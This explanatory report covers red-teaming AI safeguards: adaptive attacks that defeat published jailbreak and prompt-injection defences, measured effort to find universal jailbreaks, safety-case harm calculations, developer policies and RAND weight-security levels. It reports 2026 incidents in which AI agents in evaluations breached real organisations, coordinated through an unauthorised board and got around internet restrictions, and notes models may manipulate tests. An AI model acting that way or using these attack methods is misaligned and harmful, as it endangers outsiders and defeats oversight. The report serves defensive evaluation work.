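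| Chance of success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 300 attempts | After 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 26% | over 99.9% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% | 63% |

The bottom row shows how a test can miss a weakness that matters. A red team that makes 300 attempts has only a 3 percent chance of finding a weakness that shows up once in 10,000 attempts. If the public then makes 10,000 attempts, somebody will probably find it.

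The same formula helps interpret a test in which every attempt fails. If the true success rate were 1 percent, 300 failures in a row would happen only about 5 percent of the time, so 300 straight failures are fairly good evidence that the rate is below 1 percent. As a rule of thumb, n failures and no successes support an upper limit of about 3/n on the success rate, with 95 percent confidence. To support a limit of one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 attempts, which a program can make but human experts can't.

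### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, regardless of earlier failures. This is reasonable for an attacker who sends random variations without reading the replies. An adaptive attacker learns from the replies, so the chance can rise from one attempt to the next.

An attacker might make 50 attempts that each have a 0.1 percent chance of working, notice a promising approach in the replies, and then make 50 more that each have a 5 percent chance. The probability of at least one success in the 100 attempts would be about 93 percent. A tester who measured only the early attempts and put 0.1 percent into the formula would estimate it at less than 10 percent.

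Some tests measure only an attacker's early attempts, before it has learned from the defending model's responses. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios in which an attacking language model sees the defending model's earlier responses and changes its approach from round to round. The defending model has no memory of earlier rounds. When the researchers counted only the attacker's first turn, the success rate was between 0 and 1 percent.

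Dependence between attempts can also make the formula too pessimistic. Suppose the average success rate is 1 percent because every attempt fails on half of the mailboxes and 2 percent of attempts succeed on the other half. After 300 attempts on a randomly chosen mailbox, the attacker's chance of at least one success is about 50 percent, not the 95 percent the formula gives. Similarly, repeating one ineffective attack 300 times adds little to the chance of success. Testers should therefore report results for each target separately and show how the number of successes grows with the number of attempts. They should also restart some attacks from scratch, in case a run has got stuck.

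### Twelve published defences, tested again

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, the largest demonstration of the difference between fixed and adaptive tests. They attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most with reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

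The four types of defence added instructions emphasising the user's real request, trained the model on known attacks, used a separate detector to flag suspicious text, or relied on a check whose details the attacker was not supposed to know. The researchers chose attack methods they thought likely to work against each defence. Their automated attackers all followed the same cycle of proposing an input, scoring the result, keeping the promising inputs and revising them. They also held a competition with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Each challenge was beaten by at least one participant.

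Most of the defences failed more than 90 percent of the time. Two that added instructions had limited fixed attacks to success rates as low as 1 percent, but the automated search succeeded against both more than 95 percent of the time. Attacks on a model trained to resist prompt injection succeeded 96 percent of the time, compared with a previously reported 2 percent. The most resistant detector, PIGuard, still failed 71 percent of the time. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, completed from 74 percent to 39 percent, so a test of a defence has to include ordinary tasks as well as attacks.

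Results for OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini show how misleading a fixed list can be. The standard attack never succeeded against it, even with no added defence, so a deployer who replayed only that attack would have concluded that the model was safe without one. But the adaptive search succeeded in 75 percent of cases without a defence, and in 47 to 81 percent with one, depending on the defence.

In one case, knowing a defence's design made attacks more successful. MELON, a defence that depends on a hidden check, was tested with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model. It failed 76 percent of the time against a search for attacks that used no knowledge of the defence, and 95 percent of the time when the search used full knowledge of it. Secrecy therefore gave some protection, but much less than a developer relying on it would want.

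When the automated search succeeded, it typically took about 13 queries against undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 110 against GPT-5 Mini with MELON, few enough for even an amateur to make. However, the search received more feedback than most attackers would. Against the detectors, for instance, it was given the confidence score for each input, which a commercial service might hide.

A comparison between people and an automated search suggests why a bounty is worth paying for. On 29 scenarios that both attempted, the participants as a group succeeded every time, while the search succeeded in 69 percent with up to 800 queries per scenario. Of the three people who tried all 29, the best succeeded in 75 percent and the other two did worse than the search, so much of the group's strength came from having many people with different ideas. The search had only one run at each scenario and usually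 stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. Nasr and colleagues think that several independent runs would have helped it considerably.

In one of the competition's scenarios, participants succeeded with 11.1 percent of their submissions against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 0.4 percent when MELON protected it. Even at 0.4 percent, the independence formula gives an attacker a 70 percent chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. A skilled attacker's chance may be higher, because beginners and people who submitted the same text repeatedly lower the average. In some other scenarios, participants succeeded more often with a defence in place than without one.

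The numbers can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks for different types of defence. They also left out designs in which the assistant fixes its plan before it reads any untrusted text, because those designs rule out most of the chosen attacks. The results are therefore strong evidence against trusting fixed tests, but weaker evidence that every possible defence fails.

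Automated testing can also give misleading results. One of the attacking models learned to raise its score by exploiting a quirk in the scoring, which showed nothing useful about the defence, so the researchers checked the successful attacks by hand. A deployer who automates both the attacks and the scoring should have someone read a sample of the results, including some failed attacks.

### Hours of expert work

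Success rates don't show how much work an attack took to develop. The UK AI Security Institute has measured this by counting the hours its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of harmful requests. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), the institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but those for biological misuse had become much harder to find. Finding one took about ten minutes of expert time for one model and more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, for another released six months later.

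A deployer can compare the hours a safeguard holds out with the time each grade of attacker has. Seven hours is much longer than ten minutes, but it is less than a day's work for the OC2 professional, who has several weeks. It is also less than the several days an OC1 attacker has, though he would probably need much longer than seven hours because he lacks the skill. On this evidence, the safeguards had become a serious obstacle to amateurs, but a determined professional could still get past them.

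The measurement compares only two models from 2025 in one field, and a different group of experts might have been faster or slower. It also covers only the effort of finding a jailbreak. Once someone publishes a working one, others can use it with no expertise and in hardly any time until the developer blocks it. A deployer should therefore record how long the experts took, what they knew at the start, and how quickly the developer could detect and stop the attack.

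### A realistic attacker or the strongest one

Researchers disagree about whether tests should imitate likely attackers or the strongest conceivable one. The case for realism goes back to *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018). Many researchers at the time studied attackers who wanted a program to misidentify a picture but could change the picture only by amounts too small for people to notice. Gilmer and colleagues had difficulty finding real attackers who faced that restriction. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over, and a defence against invisible changes won't prevent either.

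Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they recommend giving human red teams the details of every defence. They chose to ask whether a defence works at all rather than how hard it is to break. In their view, a defence that a cluster of processors could overcome in 24 hours should not count as truly secure. These choices make sense because designs leak, computing gets cheaper, and a defence that depends on the attacker's ignorance may fail suddenly when somebody publishes how it works.

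A sufficiently strong attacker beats almost everything, so testing against one doesn't help the deployer choose. By that standard, both models in the UK institute's comparison failed, although one took 40 times as long to break. Even Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have some practical value because they stop unsophisticated attacks. Detectors may therefore be enough for a staff pilot if the deployer expects nothing worse.

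The two positions overlap, because a more realistic test can also be a harder one. The man who knocks over the stop sign, for example, is less restricted than the attacker in the studies that Gilmer and colleagues criticised. The positions still differ on how much skill, money and knowledge to assume an attacker has. The right level depends partly on whether other people can reuse a successful attack. In the public release of the email assistant, one expert may find an attack that thousands of amateurs then copy, so the testers should be as capable as the best attacker likely to try. An attack on the ministry may depend on one official's permissions and habits, so the test should reproduce those closely.

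In both settings, it is reasonable to assume that attackers have realistic goals and access, but that they know more than they probably do. The deployer can easily give testers this extra knowledge, and attackers may well obtain it eventually.

Even very strong tests have a limit. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the Canadian institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe", as quoted by Zhang. He did not expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future. Anthropic acknowledged a similar difficulty that month. Despite extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction.

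Krueger's point follows from how these tests work. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed attack shows only that these testers didn't find one in the time they had. The claim that no attacker could succeed needs support from the system's design. For example, an assistant with no means of sending documents can't be tricked into sending one by any email, and establishing this doesn't require 30,000 attempts.

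### When the test does the damage

A strong test of an AI system's hacking ability gives a capable model tools and a target. If the test environment has a gap, the model may attack somebody who never agreed to take part. This happened several times in 2026.

In the most serious known case, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, between 11 and 13 July during a cyber evaluation. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged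 more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be attacking mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked, not to steal the answers.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations, the earliest of them in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that one model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026).

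Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, then announced a wider pause in September after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that the wider pause covered evaluations as well as other training and use of its most capable models with tools. Such pauses protect outsiders, but they also delay the evidence a developer needs for its next decision, so poor containment can leave a developer knowing less about its own model.

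Connecting a test to the real internet makes it more realistic but harder to contain, which puts other internet users at risk. The UK AI Security Institute has shown that testers can learn a lot from a closed simulation instead. With OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off, an early version of GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The targets were simulated, so the attacks harmed no real organisation.

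The Navy's procedures address the same danger when the attackers are human. Before a test, OPTEVFOR requires planners to list the components that testers must not touch and to set the conditions for going ahead. The red team visits the site, usually about a month beforehand, to brief the staff and discuss how to handle incidents. It has to work on site because it does not yet have accredited equipment for remote attacks.

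AI evaluations need technical barriers as well as rules, since a model may not keep to a written list of forbidden targets. For the email assistant, the testers can use invented mailboxes and documents, and a mail server that delivers only to addresses they control. Before they send the first hostile email, they should try to get a message out of this environment themselves. Someone with the authority to stop the test should also watch the outgoing traffic while it runs.

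## Deciding whether the test results permit release

A red team might report that 300 attacks on a system failed and that one expert found a jailbreak in seven hours. To decide from those results whether to release the system, the deployer has to estimate how much harm the expected attackers would do with it and compare the estimate with a limit chosen beforehand. The deployer can set out this reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting.

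*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model couldn't give attackers dangerous help even without safeguards. If the model could give such help, the developer needs a control case, arguing that safeguards keep the risk tolerably low. Control cases are harder to make because they depend on how long attackers will keep trying.

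### Measuring the effort of getting past the safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) presents a control case for an imaginary developer. The attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The budget falls between the limits for OC2 and OC3, but the attacker's skill is closer to OC1.

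Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests representing the help an attacker would need. Red-teamers then try to get the protected model to answer these requests, in any order and any wording. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). The scores are used to plot a curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests the model had fulfilled for that person after a given amount of time.

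The developer tests account bans separately, because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would have little time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer lets red-teamers keep their accounts but tells them when it would have banned them, and adds to their total the time they would have needed to regain access. A second team measures that time by trying to get around the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't use.

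Red-teamers also need a reason to try hard. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a bonus for getting past the safeguards, not hiring anyone who owns shares in the developer, and dropping contractors who do much worse than the rest.

The shape of the curve also matters because once an attacker has a universal jailbreak, every later request takes almost no effort. The seven hours that the UK AI Security Institute's experts needed to find one would add little to an attempt that takes weeks. But if the developer finds and blocks the jailbreak within a day, the attacker has to start looking again. The imaginary developer therefore retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, including some it buys on black markets.

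### Turning effort into expected harm

Clymer and colleagues put these curves into an uplift model, which compares a world with the protected assistant to a world without it. In either world, the expected harm in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The chance of success for an attacker who spends time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success over attempts of all lengths. The uplift is R with the protected assistant minus R without an assistant, and the developer releases the assistant only if the uplift is below its limit.

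Safeguards lower the risk by using up attackers' time. If a task takes 20 days with an unprotected assistant and getting past the safeguards takes another 30, an attacker needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success, and some will give up sooner.

The same method works for smaller harms, such as fraud committed with the email assistant. In this example, which uses invented numbers, amateur attackers spend a day and a half getting past the safeguards for every day of useful work with the assistant. An attacker with 50 days therefore gets 20 useful days, and one with 100 days gets 40.

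| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attempts | Chance of success without the assistant | With the unprotected assistant | With the protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 50 days | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 100 days | 20% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
| Average | | 1.1% | 4.8% | 1.6% |

The assistant would raise the average chance of success by 3.7 percentage points without safeguards and by 0.5 points with them. If amateurs make 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs victims $50,000, the added harm is $1.85 million a year without safeguards and $250,000 with them. A developer that limits added harm to $1.5 million a year would release only the protected version.

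### Changing the attacker's grade

Whether the results permit release depends on who the developer expects to misuse the assistant. The next table repeats the calculation for three grades of adversary, again with invented numbers and with the safeguards switched on.

| | OC1 amateurs | OC2 professionals | OC3 gangs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People or gangs who could try | 20,000 | 2,000 | 50 |
| Share who try in a year | 5% | 20% | 10% |
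| Attempts in a year | 1,000 | 400 | 5 |
| Added chance of success | 0.5 points | 6 points | 1 point |
| Harm per success | $50,000 | $100,000 | $5 million |
| Added harm in a year | $250,000 | $2.4 million | $250,000 |

If the developer expects only amateurs, the assistant passes. Adding the professionals brings the total to $2.65 million, so the assistant fails. The professionals get past the safeguards faster than the amateurs and know how to use the help. The harm the assistant adds doesn't always increase with the attacker's capability. The gangs are more capable than the professionals, but the assistant adds little to their chances because they already employ people who write convincing letters.

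The developer can also work backwards from the limit. The amateurs and gangs together account for $500,000, which leaves $1 million for the professionals. To stay within that, the developer could either strengthen the safeguards enough to cut the professionals' added chance of success from 6 points to 2.5, or limit how many letters an account can send so that each success costs victims about $42,000 instead of $100,000.

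The average annual loss is less useful at the foreign ministry, where few people could misuse the assistant but one success could be disastrous. If one disloyal official appears every five years and has a 50 percent chance of copying the archive, the chance of a theft in any given year is about 10 percent. The ministry may reject that risk even if the average annual loss looks small.

These results also go out of date. Clymer and colleagues would keep the red team working after release and give the developer one month to correct any rise in risk that threatens the limit. When they simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak with their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit. In the fraud example, a month without working safeguards would add about $133,000 to the amateurs' total. The one-month rule would be too slow for an attack that takes only a few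 days, a problem they leave unsolved.

### How far the guesses can be trusted

An obvious objection is that nobody knows how many people would try, or how much each would gain. Clymer and colleagues call theirs "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think an uncertain model is generally better than none. Much of the evidence in their safety case is expert judgement.

A conclusion about release can sometimes hold even if the estimates behind it are wrong. Suppose each of the four inputs for the amateurs (the number of people, the share who try, the added chance of success and the harm per success) could be off by a factor of two. If all four errors went the same way, the true figure could be 16 times the estimate, or $4 million. If the errors are unrelated, they partly cancel out, and a factor of four is a more reasonable allowance. That gives at most $1 million, which is still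 under the limit. For the professionals, the same allowance gives a range from $600,000 to $9.6 million, so the calculation doesn't show whether they alone would exceed the limit. The errors may be related, though, since a new tool that makes fraud easier would probably encourage more people to try it, and a factor of four could then be too small.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes Bayesian networks as a better way to handle such uncertainty. A Bayesian network links quantities by probabilities, so that new evidence about one updates the estimates of the others. For example, a test showing that a model writes better phishing emails would raise the estimated chance that victims respond. Where data are missing, the network can use experts' estimates, weighted by how confident the experts are. This makes the guesses easier to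 inspect and revise, but it doesn't correct a bad guess about how many people will attempt an attack.

Developers can also choose a cautious value for every estimate. Clymer and colleagues warn that too much caution amounts to "crying wolf" and burdens companies for no benefit. In the fraud example, multiplying every estimate by four would block a release that added only $400,000 of harm.

A safety case relies on the assumption that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does after release. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues supported this assumption partly with research suggesting that models could not fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. It has since become harder to defend. By July 2026, Anthropic was warning in its safety policy that AI may be increasingly able to detect and manipulate tests, so a developer making the same case now would need new evidence.

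### Policies that tie safeguards to attackers

The major developers' policies follow a similar order but mostly use descriptions instead of numbers. They set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Some thresholds also specify who would use the model.

Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) deployment standard, first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, is a well-documented example. It requires safeguards that are "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the attackers these safeguards are meant to stop as individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A separate ASL-3 security standard covers theft of the model's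 weights.

The experts Anthropic consulted thought AI would help such people mostly through repeated assistance over a long period. Anthropic therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks and made no special effort to block single, widely available facts, such as the chemical formula of sarin. Its main safeguard is a set of misuse classifiers, separate models that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. At first they covered only biological weapons. Slower monitoring systems look for what the classifiers miss, Anthropic pays bounties to people who report jailbreaks, and outside firms watch public forums and black markets. Anthropic aims to reinforce the classifiers within days or weeks of discovering a jailbreak, and it can exempt vetted users from some of the blocking.

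These measures resemble those in Clymer and colleagues' example, which ends by comparing an estimate of expected harm with a limit. Anthropic instead listed its measures under each requirement of the standard and said it believed that together they were robust enough, without publishing an estimate of expected harm.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. The threshold for known chemical and biological weapons still concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. The threshold for novel weapons covers those that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and it concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. A model crosses this threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom such a team would otherwise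 have to recruit. The team's budget falls between the upper limits of OC3 and OC4.

For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that all developers have safeguards that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to defeat reliably. Anthropic itself commits only to protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, although it designed ASL-3 for much less capable attackers. It says it can't commit to the stricter standard alone. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic met its goal of building a red-teaming method at least as good at finding jailbreaks as all its bounty participants together. Anthropic hopes such testing will eventually help it stay ahead of state-sponsored attackers.

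OpenAI's policy defines its cyber levels by the target and by how much the model can do alone. In Jackson and colleagues' summary of the 2025 version, a model is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. This definition doesn't specify who is using the model, so a deployer worried about amateurs would have to work out separately what an amateur could get the model to do.

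OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting this policy, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before outside release.

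Google DeepMind comes closest to the expected-harm calculation. Version 3.0 of its framework, as Jackson and colleagues quote it, sets a cyber threshold at the point where a model provides enough uplift for "additional expected harm at severe scale", but the definition doesn't put a number on "severe".

Jackson and colleagues object to such vague words, and to thresholds that treat a model just below the line as safe. A few developers do give figures. xAI, for instance, defines a catastrophic event as one that causes more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An early draft of OpenAI's policy suggested treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled the productivity of people carrying out cyber operations, but OpenAI removed that figure.

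They also object to the baseline many developers use, which counts only the harm a new model adds beyond existing AI. If ten developers each add $1 million of harm, each stays under a $1.5 million limit, but together they add $10 million. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons partly avoids this problem by measuring the model's help against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A deployer can make both this comparison, which captures the accumulated danger, and one with today's tools, which shows what one more release would change.

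### When the developer can't rule the danger out

Test results are often inconclusive. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not established that the model needed ASL-3 protections. Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not rule out the danger, so it applied the stronger protections as a precaution and kept the option of removing them later.

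Under this precautionary rule, the developer must apply stronger safeguards unless it can show that they aren't needed. The rule makes sense when the burden of the safeguards is much smaller than the harm they might prevent. Anthropic expected its classifiers to need only moderate extra computing and to block a small amount of legitimate use. In the fraud example, the rule would require the developer to treat the professionals as over the limit, because their range extends far above it.

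OpenAI applied the same rule to hacking in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical abilities in the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and planned to have government agencies and independent organisations evaluate the model before deployment.

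The rule gives less guidance once developers can rarely rule a danger out. In February, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged on its policy's web page that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. This was separate from the company's doubts about the same model and weapons. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold, but said that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

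Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology when it rewrote its policy. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. A longer trial in a real laboratory, which Anthropic had supported, also gave ambiguous results. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

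Precaution also requires stronger safeguards that the developer can put in place. Anthropic could implement ASL-3, but thought that the protections its old policy would have required at higher levels might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. It replaced the fixed lists of future safeguards with a requirement for a "strong argument" that the risk is contained, which gives the developer more room for judgement. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports, citing a company filing, that in November 2026 Anthropic declared its research threshold met based on what it expected from future models.

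### Who checks the developer's judgement

A developer that earns money from a release has a reason to find its own safety argument convincing. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the Responsible Scaling Policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI may consult an internal advisory group, and a committee of its foundation's board oversees the process. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that because Anthropic can change its policy at any time, the policy rests on trust and is a plan rather than a set of commitments. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, objects that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work.

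Anthropic responds mainly by publishing a risk report every three to six months and, in some cases, having outsiders review it. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive a nearly complete copy. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and they are free to disagree in public. If Anthropic justifies a release largely by arguing that other companies' models already pose similar risks, its board and a separate oversight trust must also approve the report.

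External review is required only if a report covers a model past the research threshold and leaves out so much that the public can't judge its conclusions. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed that threshold. The trust can request a review in other cases. Reviewers can't block a release, so their influence depends on whether Anthropic would go ahead after they had publicly called its argument weak.

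Reviewers can find a biased estimate or an overlooked attacker, but they can't make up for inconclusive tests. They would be most useful to the email assistant's developer before it knows the results. The developer could ask them to set the harm limit and estimate for themselves how many professionals would try, then publish their numbers beside its own.

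## Securing the model against theft

The safety case for the email assistant assumes that people use it through the developer's service. Misuse classifiers, account checks and monitoring run on the developer's computers, so a thief who copies the weights and runs them elsewhere escapes these safeguards. Refusal training is part of the weights, but the thief can undo much of it with further training. The developer also can't block new jailbreaks on the stolen copy or cut off the thief's access to it.

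In the fraud example, if a thief published the weights, the added harm from amateurs would rise from $250,000 to $1.85 million a year, which is over the developer's limit. The harm would continue in later years because nobody can recall the copies.

Running a stolen model costs far less than building one. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and it estimated in 2024 that generating text with such a model cost less than a cent per word. A thief who has the weights also needs the architecture (the arrangement of the network's parts), but may be able to work it out from the weights. RAND notes that a Meta model leaked in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024, and considers at least one of them among the most capable models of its time.

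### From attack routes to security levels

RAND derived its five security levels from the 38 attack methods that its experts had rated. These routes to the weights fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising passwords and other credentials
- breaking the system that controls access
- bypassing that system, for example through a forgotten copy
- attacks specific to AI
- getting at isolated networks or listening in on communications
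- entering buildings or tampering with equipment
- compromising suppliers
- recruiting, planting or pressuring people

Most of these routes have been used in real attacks. RAND included a few without public evidence because experts considered them likely or knew of secret cases.

RAND treated a route as feasible for a grade of attacker if the experts scored it above 1 out of 5. It generally assigned the measures against a route to the lowest security level whose attacker could use that route. The scores below are RAND's, and the last column shows the result of applying this rule to them.

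| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 | Defences start at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software that the owner has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL1 |
| Finding and using an unknown software flaw | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 | SL2 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | SL3 |
| Reading signals that leak from equipment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | SL4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | SL5 |

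The rule is cautious, since a score of 2 counts as much as a 5, but RAND did not apply it mechanically. Planting a malicious portable device scores 2 even for amateurs, yet routine sweeps for unauthorised devices begin only at SL3. RAND also considered how measures work together and revised the levels after several rounds of expert comments.

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

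| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates, a reputable cloud provider's data centre |
| SL2 | OC2 | Weights stored only on servers, encryption keys in a dedicated system, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | OC3 | Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy, approval by several people for sensitive actions, an insider-threat programme, an elite outside red team |
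| SL4 | OC4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, confidential computing, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | OC5 | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, mathematical verification of key hardware, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware that processes them. The experts RAND consulted strongly agreed that it was an important next step, though it was not ready for production use in mid-2024.

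RAND defines systems at SL1 to SL4 as able to "likely thwart" their attackers, but requires only that an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to stop most of its attackers. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued about details of SL3. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

### Attacks that only states are likely to manage

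RAND's count of eight routes that only OC4 or OC5 attackers could probably use seems too low, since its own table of scores contains at least nine.

| Route | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past physical entry controls | 3 | 5 |
| Placing an agent among job candidates | 3 | 5 |
| Using leverage over the organisation | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 2 | 4 |
| Reading signals that leak from equipment | 2 | 3 |
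| Breaking into physically protected hardware | 2 | 3 |
| Model extraction, meaning recovery of the weights through queries | 2 | 3 |
| Planting a deliberate backdoor in the access-control system | 2 | 2 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 2 |

The three highest-scoring routes involve people, physical entry and outside pressure. A software company could have excellent network security and still be unprepared for all three. It might not notice the gap, because a red team recruited from ordinary cybersecurity firms may never try to get a spy hired. For SL4, RAND therefore wants testers with experience of dealing with intelligence agencies.

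These scores are also among the least certain, because the experts disagreed about attacks outside ordinary cybersecurity and about the strongest attackers. A developer could reasonably treat a score of 2 as a reason to investigate a route before paying to block it.

### Why one strong defence is not enough

A thief needs only one route that works, so RAND warns that extra spending on one category does not make up for a gap in another. For example, strong encryption doesn't help if an engineer has left a second copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. RAND gives this route a score of 2 for amateurs and 5 for states.

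RAND recommends several independent layers of protection along each attack route: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer stopped 90 percent of the attacks that reached it, two layers would let through one attack in 100, four one in 10,000, and eight one in 100 million. These figures hold only if the layers are fully independent, which is rare in practice because one administrator may control several layers and a flaw in one supplier's product may affect them all. A deployer should therefore look for anything that could defeat two layers at once.

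Limiting how fast data can leave the system slows theft because the weights are so large. Suppose they occupy two terabytes. Over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes. If the hardware limited outgoing data to 200 kilobytes a second, copying them would take about 116 days, which gives the defenders much longer to notice.

That limit would still let one server send text to about 1,000 users at 200 bytes a second each. But a service with a million users needs 1,000 such servers, and a thief who controlled all of them could take a different piece from each and assemble a full copy in less than three hours. The limit therefore works best when the servers are hard to compromise together. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective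 and very disruptive.

They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said the number must fall to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical. Part of the disagreement disappears if researchers can work through an interface that lets them study the model without copying it.

### What developers promise

Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, the companion to the deployment standard for Claude Opus 4, covers theft by non-state attackers, such as criminal groups, corporate spies and terrorist organisations. It does not cover theft by a state that specifically targets the company. When Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, the standard also excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders compromised by a state.

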